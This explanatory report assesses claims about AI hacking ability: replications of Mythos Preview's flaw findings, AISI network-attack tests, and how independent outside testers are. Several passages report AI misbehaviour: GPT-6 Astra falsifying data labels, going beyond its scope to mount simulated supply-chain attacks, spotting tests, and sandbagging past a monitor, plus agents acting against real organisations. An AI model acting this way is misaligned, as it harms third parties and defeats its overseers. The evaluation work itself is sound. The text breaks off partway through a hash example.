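In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. METR's description largely supports this, though OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. Blumenthal's office also wrote that researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and took this as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The investigators' 90% coverage isn't evidence against a broader operation, because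 it applies only to the main message board during the agreed week.

### Questions for the next report

These two cases suggest what a reader should ask if Larch announces that criminals used its model against 20 companies and that the model did 90% of the work.

| Question | An answer that would help |
|---|---|
| How many attacks succeeded, and who confirmed them? | Three of 20, and two of the victims have published their own accounts |
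| What is the 90% a share of? | Working time, including the time people spent preparing the attack |
| What did the model get wrong? | The number of false claims of success in a sample of the logs |
| What could the attackers have done without it? | A comparison with standard tools on a copy of one victim's network |
| Were the safeguards on? | Yes, and the attackers got past them by lying about who they were |
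| What can defenders look for? | Published indicators, or a list of the kinds of organisation that received them |
| Who chose the records that outsiders saw? | The outsiders did, and they tested a random sample for gaps |

Larch may have a good reason for being unable to answer some of these questions, such as a victim that doesn't want to be named. Which gaps matter most depends on the claim. To show that its model can take part in a real attack, Larch mainly needs confirmation from the victims and a record of the model's actions. To show that the model makes criminals much more dangerous, it also needs the comparison with standard tools, which Anthropic didn't provide for GTG-1002.

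## Repeating published results with other models

When a software maker fixes a flaw and publishes the details, anyone can give the old code to another model and see whether it finds the same flaw. Outsiders need only the code and some money for computing, without access to the AI developer's model or its logs. Security companies began trying this within days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

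Repeating a published result with another model tests whether the capability is exclusive to the original model, not whether the original result was real. Suppose Larch announces that its model found a flaw in an email program and that no other model could have found it. The program's maintainers settle the first claim when they confirm and repair the flaw. If a cheap public model then finds the flaw from the same starting point, this disproves Larch's second claim but not its first. If the public model fails, the second claim gains only a little support, because someone with a better scaffold or more patience might have succeeded.

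Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, so it mattered whether other models were as capable. The head start is worth much less if attackers can already use a comparable model.

### Eight models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tried small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Several of these models are available for anyone to download. Fort has a commercial interest in the result because he is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and repairing software flaws. He published the full transcripts of his prompts and the models' responses.

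Fort's main test used the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, for which Anthropic says Mythos Preview wrote a working attack by itself. He gave eight models only the function (a self-contained block of code) that contains the flaw. In a single request to each model, he included the code and explained what the function does and which of its inputs comes from the network. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

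Recognising this flaw is evidently easy once you know where to look. But the function takes up only about 60 of the roughly 7.5 million lines in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Fort acknowledges that his models would do no better, and perhaps worse, in a fully autonomous scan. He argues, perhaps correctly, that well-designed software can narrow the search before the model sees any code, but this test doesn't show that it can.

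The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, even with a hint in the prompt about the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F, and GPT-OSS-120b, a downloadable model, got an A+ for recovering the whole published explanation. Kimi K2 got an A- for recovering part of it, and Fort counted the other six models as failures. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

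Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning that a model can excel at one security task and fail at another. He is probably right, but each model answered these two questions only once, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't run any of their plans. None of them proposed the method Mythos Preview had used, and he suggests that models of its class may be better at this step. His study therefore counts against Anthropic's claimed lead in finding flaws, for which the evidence was already weak, but has little bearing on the claim about exploiting them.

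### Clearing the repaired code

After Fort published the study, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test and added a control on 9 April, running the flawed and repaired versions through the models three times each. These are the results for the six models that completed every run.

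| Model | Flawed code flagged | Repaired code cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Sensitivity, the share of real flaws a test flags, was 100%. Specificity, the share of sound cases it correctly leaves unflagged, was 33%. The bottom three models would have got the same scores by answering "vulnerable" every time without reading the code. The original result of eight out of eight couldn't show this because every model in that test saw only flawed code.

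A low specificity does enormous damage in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model with these rates flags all ten, along with two-thirds of the 9,990 sound files:

9,990 × 2/3 = 6,660 false alarms.

Only one report in 667 would be real. If a maintainer needed half an hour to check each report, finding the ten flaws would take more than 3,300 hours.

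The false-alarm rate on ordinary files should be lower than two-thirds, because most files look nothing like a known flaw. The repaired function, by contrast, is a near-copy of the flawed one and still contains the risky-looking step, which an added check has made safe. Fort also thinks his prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something. But there are so many more sound files than flawed ones that a 5% rate would still produce about 500 false alarms, and a 1% rate about 100.

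GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three runs are too few to rely on. A model that wrongly flagged the repaired code half the time would still have a one in eight chance of clearing it in all three runs. All 36 runs also concern a single function, so they are weak evidence of how any of these models would handle different code.

### From one function to a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection about the search by building a simple scanner that works through a program file by file. The scanner has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, sends a second request to look for flaws, and then runs several rounds of checks to try to remove false alarms. Given the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they wrongly reported it in the repaired version in 1 of 18.

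Three of the six had also taken the earlier test. Their detections fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9, while their correct clearances rose from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9. Having to read a whole file may explain part of the fall in detections. At its overall rates, the scanner would find about seven of the ten flaws in the imaginary program and raise 555 false alarms, which is far more manageable. However, Fort seems to have counted a run on the repaired file as correct if it did not report this particular flaw, even if it reported others that did not exist.

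Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. He reviewed the 30 or 40 with the highest confidence ratings and reported several bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees. This is good evidence that cheap models can find some new bugs without being told where to look, though Fort doesn't say how many of the hundreds were real.

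*System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun of the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two downloadable models. The first run alone would have suggested a failed replication, because both models seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check, and GPT-OSS-20b's rounds of checking gave conflicting results. But in repeat runs on the file containing the flaw, Gemma found it all 17 times, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the checks in 11 of 14 runs.

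Repeating the runs didn't fix the false alarms. Gemma's first run on the 50 files left 30 findings marked as valid. The author read them all and judged only one to be a real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. At that rate, a scan of the whole kernel would leave about 21,000 findings, while Fort's scan with another model left hundreds. The 50 files handle requests from other machines and may look riskier than most, so that estimate may be too high, but readers still shouldn't assume that one model's false-alarm rate applies to another.

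The author then added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 findings to five. Those five still needed manual review. The author added the stage after reading the 30 findings, so it needs to be tested on new code.

### The same model with opposite results

Two other companies gave Claude Opus 4.6 the OpenBSD file that contains the old flaw. The model found the flaw in all three runs in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, but in none of the eight runs in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026). If the two set-ups had been equally good, chance would have put all three successes in Vidoc's runs only about once in 165 times. Strict marking doesn't explain the difference either, because Opus named the wrong function in all eight failures.

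The scaffold probably explains the result. Vidoc Security had the model divide the file into sections, then started a separate agent on each section and let it consult the rest of the code. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections, so a single "attempt" could involve dozens of searches. According to Vidoc Security, the model itself chose the lines each agent was told to focus on during the planning step, so the prompts did not contain hints from the researchers. Semgrep used a much simpler request to find the vulnerability in the file.

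Vidoc Security tried five of Anthropic's examples with two public models, three times each.

| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, an encryption library | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video software | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial | Partial |

The title overstates the result, since only five of the ten combinations were full reproductions. The best run on wolfSSL identified a missing check in the right place but got the check's purpose wrong. A different scaffold may do better. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that an agent running on the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos. Vidoc Security didn't try to reproduce the attacks, and it didn't report how many false alarms came from the other sections of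 each file.

Semgrep tested five models eight times on each of two files, and none of the 80 runs got full marks. Three runs reported the right function as their main finding, and another 18 mentioned it. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the nature of the flaw in every run, but none of these answers got full marks because the strict marking also required a detail about the flaw's size. Semgrep's conclusion that the models fail without "extremely revealing hints" is therefore fair for whole files but too harsh for the FreeBSD function.

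Readers can work this out because Semgrep published the grade for every run. They can also spot an inconsistency between the text, which lists five misses and three empty answers for DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function, and the table of totals, which lists three runs with the right main finding.

All three companies drew conclusions that suit their business. AISLE and Vidoc Security concluded that the system around the model matters most, and both sell such systems. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the code worth examining. These conclusions may all be correct, but readers should give more weight to the run-by-run results than to the headlines.

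### What a fair replication needs

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that outside researchers had only public models, so none of these studies could test Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's OpenBSD finding came from 1,000 runs spread over the whole system. Mythos Preview's success rate at finding the flaw with Semgrep's prompt and a single file is unknown, so it can't be compared with the public models' failures. The studies also differ from one another in most of the conditions that matter.

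| Condition | Fort, one function | Fort, scanner | Vidoc Security | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The flawed function, with hints | The right file | The right file | The right file, then the function |
| Repaired code as a control | Added on 9 April | Yes | No | No |
| Runs per model | 1, later 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Count of false alarms in other code | No | Partial, from the kernel scan | No | No |
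| Published evidence | Full transcripts | Scanner code and sample outputs | Prompt excerpts and one transcript | Marks for every run |

A fair replication would give every model the same instructions and the same starting information, ideally the whole codebase, since searching it is most of the work. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at detecting one class of web flaw. But Mythos ran inside a product that looks for many classes of flaw at once, and an AI judge marked its answers, while fixed rules marked the other models' answers. Semgrep discloses both differences, and either could have affected the ranking.

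Each model should also get the same budget. If a model finds a flaw in 5% of its runs, a test of eight runs will miss the flaw about two-thirds of the time, but a test of 100 runs will almost certainly find it. Since attackers can keep trying, the most useful comparison is what each model finds for the same money, including the cost of checking its false alarms.

Suppose a university wanted to test Larch's claim that only its model can find a certain kind of flaw. It could choose 20 programs, each with a flaw that became public after the models' training data ended, and turn off web search. Each model would get the flawed and repaired versions of every program, unlabeled, with $1,000 of computing for each. Reviewers would check a random sample of the models' reports without knowing which model had written each one. The university would publish the prompts and marking rules afterwards.

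The test would cost $40,000 a model, before paying the reviewers. With 20 programs, the margin of error on each model's success rate would be about 21 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that finds 12 flaws from one that finds 8. It could still detect a very large lead, which a claim of exclusivity implies.

### Pooling the public evidence

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined published scores from about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Pooling allows comparison between models evaluated on different tests and reduces the influence of saturated tests. Epoch AI also adjusted for the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and found similar results whenever it assumed that at least 50% of the tasks were solvable.

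On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). If the trend continued, a typical leading model would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

The index has the same weaknesses as its sources. Many scores come from the developers' own system cards, and the number of tries varies between tests. The index also leaves out the model's three complete attacks on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, because the institute hadn't published the average progress that the index needs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports a similar result from a US government test, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and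 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the pooled tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. To gauge how well models find them, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, because it could not identify any test of source code that the best models hadn't saturated. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities. A better model could have caused that, but so could spending 3.6 times as much on searches with older models, if the number of vulnerabilities found per dollar stayed the same. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners, so searching certainly increased. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It suspects that the model is better mainly at avoiding false alarms and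 picking out the serious flaws.

### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

The Mythos scan of curl yielded one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools, though he said it might do better on other software. The earlier tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code whose easier bugs had already been fixed.

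More flaws remained in curl. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by AISLE. It describes all 18 as additional to the Mythos finding, but Stenberg had planned to publish that finding with the same release. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool had an empty list of findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort) reports that AISLE found six more within days.

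When Mythos finds no flaws in a piece of code, that is therefore only weak evidence that the code has none. The six findings don't show that AISLE's system is better in general, because a fair comparison would run both systems on the same version of curl with the same budget. Independent researchers were also submitting reports. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the reports' quality as higher than ever. Most of these researchers presumably used public models.

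curl also provides a recent check on false alarms. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner* records that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. The precision was 91% if any real bug counts, but only 11% if the bug has to be a vulnerability. Stenberg didn't know which model the service used, and curl had recently raised its own bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

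Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in most months of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on how the program fails and usually doesn't build an attack to confirm it, so not all 180 are known to be exploitable.

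The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 bugs Mythos found with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, a ratio of more than twelve. But after February, Mozilla also built its own scaffold, connected it to its bug-handling system and ran it on many machines at once. Mozilla credits the improvement to better techniques as well as better models. It had already found what it calls an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 in this scaffold, but doesn't say how many.

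Differences between the two projects could explain their different results. curl is much smaller than Firefox, and several AI tools had already searched it for months. Stenberg was describing a single scan, while Mozilla had engineers improving the search week after week. Neither project compared Mythos Preview with an older model using the same code, tools and budget.

Mozilla could do this fairly easily, since it describes swapping models in its system as trivial. It could run Opus 4.6 on the last version of Firefox before the fixes, with the same budget that Mythos Preview had, and count how many of the 271 bugs the model finds. Mozilla already knows where the bugs are, and Opus 4.6 can't have memorised them because it came out before Mozilla fixed them.

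## Weighing tests by outside organisations

The researchers who tried to repeat Anthropic's results couldn't test Claude Mythos Preview itself, because only organisations that a developer invites can test an unreleased model. Developers often sum up the results of these tests in a sentence such as "external testing was consistent with our findings", and Anthropic wrote something very close to this about METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5.

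The sentence means that the tester found nothing to contradict the developer. Its value depends on how likely the tester was to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Larch's model is more dangerous than Larch claims, and an outside test then finds nothing. If the test would reveal the danger 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the reader should lower that chance to about 9%. If it would reveal the danger only 20% of the time, the chance falls much less:

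(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

Larch could write the same sentence in both cases.

Some testers say clearly that their evidence is weak. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, with fast access on only two of them. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the limited time, Apollo believes that low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence either way. OpenAI included that warning in the system card, but anyone who quotes only the two rates leaves it out.

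### The terms of access

Readers can look for the answers to seven questions.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who chose the tests and the pass mark? | A developer can choose tests that its model is likely to pass |
| Which checkpoint did the tester get? | The released version may be stronger or weaker |
| How long did the tester have? | A few days leave little time to improve a scaffold or follow up a surprise |
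| Were the safeguards on? | With them on, the test measures what customers can get; with them off, it measures what the model can do |
| Could the tester read the model's reasoning? | Without it, a tester may mistake a deliberate failure for a lack of ability |
| Who paid? | A tester that relies on a developer's fees has a reason not to offend it |
| Who could edit or block the report? | Readers may never see an unwelcome result |

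OpenAI reports that four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra, meaning to get round its safeguards, and found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI also checked how much of the model's skill remained after the jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks. OpenAI says it has addressed these. The companies' result therefore depends on OpenAI's criteria and doesn't mean that Astra had no jailbreaks.

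SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It still answered about one in six, though those answers can vary a lot in how risky they are. The test measures how the product behaves and provides almost no evidence about Astra's underlying knowledge.

Testers also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they see. Apollo could read Astra's but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Even testers who can read all of a model's reasoning may miss deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly 100% of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't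 evidence that it underperforms by choice, but an outside tester would struggle to notice if it did.

Payment is easier to disclose than other forms of dependence. METR and Redwood took no fee for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still redact their report.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the few outside tests of Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.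 It also covered a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

| Model | Network | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

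AISI published the counts but not the intervals, which anyone can calculate from the counts. The intervals here use an exact method because the simple margin-of-error formula works badly with so few attempts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

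These results show that the models can carry out the attack, since a single success is enough to show that. Even the bottom of the range is worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The counts are much weaker evidence about which model is better. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, one would finish at least three ahead of the other by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. The matching scores of 3 in 10 don't show that GPT-5.5 equalled the earlier checkpoint either, because one model's true rate could be 10% and the other's 60%. OpenAI's April card gave GPT-5.5's result as 1 in 10, on what appears to be the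 same network. AISI doesn't explain the change, but with ten attempts each time, luck alone could account for it.

Other results separate the models better. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These averages include the steps completed in attempts that fell short. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. There is therefore a reasonable case that the newer checkpoint is stronger, though the increase from 3 to 6 isn't the main evidence for it.

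The intervals account only for luck in repeated attempts on one network, The Last Ones. A model might do better or worse on a different network, and more attempts on this one wouldn't show that. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while the model was still making progress, and expects that the model would have done better with a higher limit.

AISI has also run short of tests that are hard enough. In its separate set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, despite a tight token limit, so AISI couldn't establish how long a task the model can handle. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Readers should check how outside testers count runs that involved cheating, just as they would with developers.

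### How the caveat travelled

AISI acknowledged the main weakness of its test, which was that its networks had no active defenders or defensive tools and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The testers also gave the model initial network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

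The Decoder kept the caveat about weak defences in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, quotes a word that doesn't appear in AISI's post. Sceptical coverage had problems too. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* correctly reports that AISI couldn't determine whether the model threatens well-defended systems. But the caption at the top of the article says the model struggles with "real‑world attack chains", which presents something AISI hadn't tested as a failure by the model.

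Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, writes that AISI's test backs up Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws. The test supports that claim only in part, because the model had to find weaknesses in AISI's practice systems, while Anthropic's claim was about unknown flaws in real, widely used software.

By May, coverage had lost more of the detail. The Decoder's story, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, was accurate, but there were only two simulations. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the counts of 6 in 10 and 3 in 10, but opens by saying that Mythos appears to have gained new capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April. The change was in which version AISI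 was able to test.

Coverage of GPT-5.5 split in the same way. The Decoder noted AISI's caveat that the network had no active defences, while Digital Today contradicted it by describing a test that simulates real networks "and defenses". Digital Today also gives AISI's scores on expert hacking tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Two weeks earlier, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73%. A reader who compared that earlier score with GPT-5.5's 71.4% would rank Mythos Preview higher.

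### What the card reports and what the tester publishes

Developers summarise outside tests in their own documents, and the testers often publish their own accounts. Comparing the two takes a few minutes and can change how a reader understands a result.

In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model failed an outside tester's simulated attack on an industrial control network. The description fits Cooling Tower. AISI adds that the model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint then completed the attack in three of ten attempts. If Epoch AI is right about the versions, anyone reassured by the card was relying on a limit that didn't apply to the model Anthropic's partners already had.

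The gap was wider for Astra. AISI tested whether it would go beyond its instructions and mount a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. The tests simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. Astra showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Because the model was the same, the drop shows the effect of clearer instructions.

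OpenAI reports all this deep in the card. The seven-point overview at the start describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but doesn't mention AISI's test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement also left out such findings.

OpenAI's account of the test also gives no figure for an earlier model. AISI made that comparison the main point of its own post on 28 September, which found that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The 29.2% may not be comparable with the card's 12%, since AISI could have used different instructions or counted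 differently. But someone who read only the card would not have known that Astra did worse than its predecessor on this test.

OpenAI's claim and AISI's finding can both be true. OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A model could easily behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hard hacking test that gives it an incentive to cheat. The overview would have been accurate if OpenAI had limited the claim to the situations it tested.

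AISI's result has an important weakness, which OpenAI also reports. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

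While comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It had deliberately given them live internet access and switched off the developers' filters. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use that access, which AISI accepts may have contributed. Willison thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI has since tightened its security. A government tester's set-up needs as much scrutiny as a developer's, particularly when the test examines how a model behaves under vague instructions.

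OpenAI and Irregular both report that Astra did much better than Sol on FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of hacking challenges. Irregular stresses that Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and OpenAI adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These limits matter because OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for its ability to attack many well-protected systems. OpenAI's own long tests support that rating, but Irregular's results don't confirm it.

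### Standards for testers

Government institutes have started to set out what testers should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) as a member of the international network of AI institutes, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals for almost all results. By that standard, AISI, whose country also belongs to the network, should have reported the wide intervals around its 3 in 10 figure.

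ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. If a tester can't publish its questions, it can still explain how it wrote and checked them. ISED also recommends keeping a large share of test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and describes impartial outsiders as well suited to holding them. A developer's own private test can't offer the same assurance, because the developer has the answers.

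ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, but doesn't specifically ask them to say whether the developer could edit or delay the report or decide which results to quote. An evaluator could follow the guidance and still leave the last question in the table unanswered.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is aimed at outside testers. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, trials of human uplift, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. Most of the disputed claims about Mythos Preview and Astra fall into those categories, so testers cannot yet settle them by citing the network's rules.

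### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies have embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

Embedding testers with the developer could fix several of the problems in the table. A tester who works there for months can examine each checkpoint as it appears, follow up odd results and notice if the developer quietly drops a test. Embedding wouldn't by itself settle who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish. Working alongside the developer's staff every day could also make evaluators more reluctant to criticise.

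METR's October study of AI research at Anthropic, published after the pledges, went much deeper than METR's ten-day test, despite Anthropic's heavy redactions. But one study of one subject falls well short of having permanent evaluators. To judge whether the companies have kept their promises, readers would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see and whether they can publish over the company's objections.

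### Can an invited tester be independent?

The main argument against relying on invited testers is that the developer can stop inviting them. A private company that depends on AI developers for business has a reason to be tactful. OpenAI describes its "longstanding relationships" with the four companies that tried to jailbreak Astra as an advantage, because they know its systems and have refined their methods over several launches. That is true, but the companies also have more to lose if they fall out with OpenAI. Testers who take no fee can face this pressure too, as METR admitted of its report on the Hugging Face attack. AISI is part of the British government and doesn't need customers, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models.

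Invited testers are the only outsiders who can test a model before its release. Without them, the public would have had only Anthropic's word for what Mythos Preview could do on a simulated network and OpenAI's for how Astra behaves.

Outside organisations can test any model that its developer offers for download, without asking permission or agreeing to edits to their report. AISI has compared such models with the leading closed ones and found that two recent ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These tests come too late to inform a release decision, but they provide a rough check on what invited testers said about the earlier closed models.

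Invited testers have so far seemed willing to publish results that developers don't welcome. AISI's post on Astra contradicted the impression OpenAI had given at launch, and METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold. The testers' dependence on developers is therefore a reason to read their reports carefully and give extra weight to unwelcome findings, but not to ignore the reports.

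Readers still can't see unpublished tests. Suppose Larch invites five organisations under agreements that let it block publication, and two of them find serious problems. Larch could quote the other three and truthfully write that their results were consistent with its own. To notice the omission, a reader would need a list of every organisation that tested the model.

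## Making withheld details checkable

Larch could list every organisation that tested its model without helping an attacker. It would have a better reason for secrecy if the model had found a flaw that nobody had fixed yet, or if a test record explained how to make a weapon. Even then, Larch could prove a few things about the material without publishing it, and could let a reviewer whom readers trust check the rest.

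### How a hash commitment works

In its April post on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used hash commitments for flaws it couldn't yet describe. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code. The developer publishes the code first and the document later, and anyone can then repeat the calculation to check that the two match.

Suppose Larch finds a flaw in a program called MAIL and wants to be able to prove this later without naming the program now. It uses a toy hash function that numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with a total of zero. For each letter of the program's name in turn, the function multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits.

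| Letter | Calculation | Digits kept |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 × 31 + 13 = 13 | 013 |
| A | 13 × 31 + 1 = 404 | 404 |
| I | 404 × 31 + 9 = 12,533 | 533 |
| L | 533 × 31 + 12 = 16,535 | 535 |

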